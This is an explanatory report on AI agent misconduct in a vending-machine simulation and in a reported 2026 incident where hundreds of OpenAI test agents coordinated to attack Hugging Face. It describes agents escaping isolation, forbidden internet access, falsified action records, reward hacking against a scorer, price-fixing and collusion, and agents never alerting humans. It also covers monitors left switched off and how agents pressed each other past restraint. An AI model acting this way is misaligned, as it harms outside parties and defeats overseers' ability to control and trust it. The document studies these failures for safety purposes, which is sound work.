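Models often recognise Vending-Bench as a simulation, which makes their conduct harder to interpret. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". It called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". If a model cheats because it believes nobody will be hurt, it would cheat less in a real shop than in the simulation.

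A simulation can also make a model look better behaved than it would be in a real business. Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to collude because it expected the simulation to punish collusion. A model with that motive might behave worse where it expected no punishment. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. The company speculates that the model avoids the offences that are easiest to detect, but there are few examples to support this.

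According to TechFeed's summary, Petersson answers the objection by saying that nobody has established that models can reliably tell a benchmark from real work, the way people can tell a video game from life. This is a good reason not to dismiss the results, but it doesn't show how often the same behaviour would occur in practice. Five days before Andon Labs' July results, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Both findings can be right, since Anthropic used standard audits and Andon Labs used a contest for money.

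Project Vend can't settle the question, because its published failures come mostly from older models in shops without rival agents, and the customers were often colleagues who enjoyed testing the shopkeeper. Andon Labs now copies real businesses into simulations, which ZenML calls "digital clones", to repeat a realistic situation many times. If a model behaves the same in the clone and in the original business, its awareness of being tested probably matters little. Over-persistence also contributed to an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, so it isn't confined to simulated shops.

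## The Hugging Face attack by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started the agents separately on a security test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Nobody had told them to form a team or target Hugging Face. They improvised a lead agent, a shared database and a common goal, all of which the thousand agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem had from the start.

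Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation, which it also published as a longer technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is by two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

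### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit known security flaws. In each task, the agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. In some tasks the flaw doesn't allow this, so no honest solution exists. The test's creators did not intend to include such tasks, but estimate that they make up 30 to 40% of the total.

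OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. The creators' estimate of 30% would be about 270 tasks, so either the estimate is too high or models had sometimes obtained a flag by an unintended route.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

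OpenAI had warning signs before the attack. On 12 May, during training, an agent that needed an unavailable file left a note on a shared internal service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. Late that month, an internal team noticed an agent using this improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to agents using the board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

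On 4 July the agents' heavy activity crashed the service. OpenAI blocked the security hole it had found and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. According to OpenAI's technical report, the people leading this response did not know about the message board. The research model had trained while the board existed, so it had probably learned to look for such channels, and erasing the messages could not undo that.

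### From a request for help to an attack

OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July with tens of thousands of agents. Over the following days, agents got past the isolation meant to contain them, and some falsified parts of the records of their own actions.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that it could not solve its task as intended. It had noticed other agents using the same internal service, so it left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

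Within hours, the group had found a way to work out the flag for any task without breaking into anything. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so each agent could have submitted its flag and passed. But agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly believed that a second check would search their records for evidence that they had used the intended flaw. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this check. An agent that had already seen its flag another way called itself "poisoned" because it expected the check to disqualify it.

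The attack grew out of that effort. Agents targeted Hugging Face to look for records of earlier test runs, or for something that would reveal how the scorer worked. One agent gained access to several accounts on 10 July and got further in the next morning. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join it. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board took part. They eventually copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data.

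Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all eleven of the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators suspect an outside process ended their runs, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July.

OpenAI did not yet know its own agents were responsible, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, agents had begun attacking OpenAI's own network and gained control of a research cluster. An alert there on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the test, and the next day it connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack.

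### How the agents organised themselves

A lead agent emerged without anyone appointing it. On 9 July a new agent joined the board with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger computing budget. PHASEONE10841 decided that the new agent could take over its research and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects.

The successor spent much of its effort directing other agents. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and recipients often passed on parts of the work. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received an assignment that traced back to it. Its share of assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July, when other agents had taken over coordinating the attack.

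Few of the agents' messages on the board were orders. The investigators used a rough automatic method to sort the messages. Of the messages it classified, more than half shared information or ideas, over a quarter were questions or requests, and only about 5% dealt with coordination, such as claiming a job or asking others to wait.

The agents developed informal rules for this coordination. They used HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a plan, and an "owner" was responsible for a shared file or project. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to use it because only the owner was supposed to make changes. It considered how the group had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. The rules worked less well when an agent gave the others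 about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and took their silence as consent.

Other habits spread by imitation. The first agent to create a personal mailbox never received a message in it. Several hours later, another agent had the same idea because the main board was too crowded, and others copied it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages so others could check who had sent them.

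Some experiments could ruin the chances of the agent that ran them. The coordinator assigned recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents with little budget left. One reluctant agent tried to delay its experiment by two hours. Another agent told it that it was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, and that the result "saves hundreds". The reluctant agent appears to have gone ahead.

The agents that volunteered for these sacrifices often gave up less than it seems, because they expected to fail anyway. One agent agreed to end its run early even though it still had a very large budget. It considered whether this would mean giving up its own chance of success, but judged that chance to be near zero already.

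### Why the group outlasted its members

An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, crashes or uses up its budget, and anything it learned but didn't share is lost. The board kept agents' posts, so later agents could continue from there. It also let the group learn from failures. When one agent tried a dangerous experiment and never reported back, the others concluded within about ten minutes that it was gone for good and warned everyone against repeating the test.

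This allowed some experiments that no single agent could have done. An agent cannot normally see how the scorer handles its answer, because its run ends when it submits. Several agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after their runs had ended. They could not benefit from it themselves, but later agents used it to plan better experiments.

Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached several of the group's milestones alone. They have no comparison run to confirm this, and some of the coordination may have been a distraction. The group never found a general way past the imagined check during the days the researchers studied.

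Other evidence also suggests that coordination may add less than it seems to. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, William Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes an Anthropic experiment in which a coordinated team found about as many security flaws as separate agents using the same number of tokens. Anderson still expects teamwork to matter more in real attacks. Working in parallel lets attackers do more before anyone responds, and agents can use each other's discoveries to decide what to look for.

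The group's work also survived the loss of most of its members. A later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the habit of signing messages. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

To find out why agents joined the attack, the investigators studied 100 that joined around the busiest hour. They had AI agents read the records and label every motive that each of the 100 expressed.

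| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of other runs | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents joined mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30 to find solutions or records. Only a quarter were carrying out an assignment, so most seem to have joined because they thought the attack might be useful. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail, but the agents' long efforts to fool the scorer are consistent with them.

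Most of them reached the board because they kept working on impossible tasks. Of the tasks discussed there, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets could be more likely to join the board. A longer run gives an agent more time to find other agents, and OpenAI reports that its agents often turned to less legitimate methods as they kept working. Persistence helps an agent finish a hard job, but it became a hazard when the job was impossible, much as single-mindedness did in the vending-machine simulations.

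The table probably understates the agents' willingness to help each other, because it covers only their reasons for joining the attack. They regularly shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and the investigators saw no sign of agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing. One possible cause is that the research model's training had rewarded teamwork, but the investigators' mandate didn't cover training.

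### They knew it was out of bounds

ExploitGym's instructions made clear that agents should use only the intended flaw. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. One noted this and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents held back. OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and stayed out of it. Another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and obeyed when a third agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person. These agents were working through a computer they had broken into, so their sense of what was acceptable was inconsistent.

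None of the agents alerted a human, and a scan of about 1,300 agents' records found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some thought reporting was not their task, or saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one. Others raised the problem on the message board, as though the other agents were the proper authority. But the agents seldom reasoned about hiding from people. Most of the deception investigators found was meant to fool the automated scorer or get past automatic security checks.

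### OpenAI's explanation and changes

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and attributes it to four patterns in the models' behaviour: reward hacking (earning a score in a way the developer did not intend), persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt goals from other agents.

Training had strengthened some of these patterns. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messaging developed from training in which agents worked together through an official tool. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common over one training run that contributed to the research model.

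OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may be optimistic, because OpenAI refined its review methods after learning what the agents had done. An alert would also have helped only if people acted on it, and in June they had let the test continue.

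After the incident, OpenAI locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of their reasoning in all training and testing that involves tool use. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI is also strengthening its sandboxes and training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from agents without authority. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

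### What six days of investigation could establish

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They had agreed with the company on seven questions, which left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate, and what the agents did after 13 July. They accepted no payment, though OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of computing. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

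The records were far too large for three people to read. They included 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack.

The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One failed to point out that an attacker's description of its own code was deceptive. An early scan for deception missed the falsified records, and the investigators could not rule out that the analysis agents had lied to them.

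The sequence of events is more reliable than the figures on motives. The first transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, but OpenAI later supplied a much fuller set. The investigators traced 100 random messages from the board, and 99 came from agents in that set. OpenAI's account agrees on the main events, but it isn't fully independent because it drew partly on the investigators' work.

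### A security failure or an alignment failure?

The incident looks at first like a failure of security and test design. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks and a shared service with security holes. It also left its monitors off and did not stop the test when an alarm sounded. If the tasks had been solvable, few of these agents would have had much reason to look for help. In early experiments after the incident, the instructions and harness OpenAI uses for customers could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

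But an impossible task explains only why an agent would look for another way to pass, not why hundreds of agents attacked an outside company after recognising that this was out of bounds, instead of stopping or reporting the problem. The hundredfold drop also fits the view that alignment failed, because it suggests that the agents' good conduct depended heavily on the instructions and software around them.

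The attack required both poor alignment, which led the agents to try it, and poor security, which let them get as far as they did. The alignment failure is harder to guard against, because even careful developers will sometimes give agents a broken task. OpenAI says it is difficult to ensure that every problem in its large training runs can be solved as intended.

It is unclear how likely a typical agent would be to join such an attack if it had the chance. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used the board, but most of the others may never have found it. Over 90% of the agents already active there joined the attack, but most of them had found the board while looking for ways to cheat, so they may not be typical.

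### When safe agents form an unsafe group

Anderson argues that a group can lack safety properties that each of its members has. For example, people can stop a single agent, but its project may continue if other agents have its notes. A group can also be harder to monitor than one agent. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers split the work into pieces that looked harmless and gave them to separate Claude sub-agents. A monitor that checked each piece separately could approve all of them.

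Running more agents raises the chance that at least one will misbehave. In an invented example, 20,000 agents work separately and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting an unauthorised message board. About 20 would do so, and hundreds of other agents may find even a single board. If the developer makes each agent 100 times less likely to start a board, the chance that at least one appears falls only from near certainty to about 18%.

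Copies of one model also tend to fail in the same way. If something in a shared environment causes one agent to go wrong, it may do the same to many others. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring agents with a different model, preferably from another family. This can be difficult in practice. For example, the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to study an attack in which it had taken part.

Agents can also weaken each other's restraint. One agent decided not to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions didn't allow it. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. The email veto shows that agents can also restrain each other, but this seems to have happened much less often.

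The incident does not fully prove Anderson's argument, because many of these agents were already trying to cheat before they met. Anderson acknowledged this before the METR and Redwood findings came out. To measure the effect of the group, OpenAI would have to give the same agents the same impossible tasks with and without access to each other's messages. Anderson also expects rogue groups to develop more ambitious goals than their members, since agents with large goals need more help. The incident is weak evidence for that, because the group sought more and more access but its main goal was still to pass its test.

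Developers can't just train agents to ignore each other, because useful teams have to share information and follow legitimate assignments. Training agents to resist manipulation can have side effects. According to Anderson, Anthropic partly blamed such training for Claude's lies and cartels in Vending-Bench Arena.

### The regulatory response

Fifteen US state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August demanding more details, CyberScoop reports. Alabama's attorney general also issued a subpoena.

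The European Commission's AI Office went further in October, when it requested information from OpenAI and from Anthropic, whose Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting. Since 2 August, the office has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models.

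Formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches that far. If it doesn't, the Commission may have little power over models that were never intended for release, such as the OpenAI model behind most of this attack.
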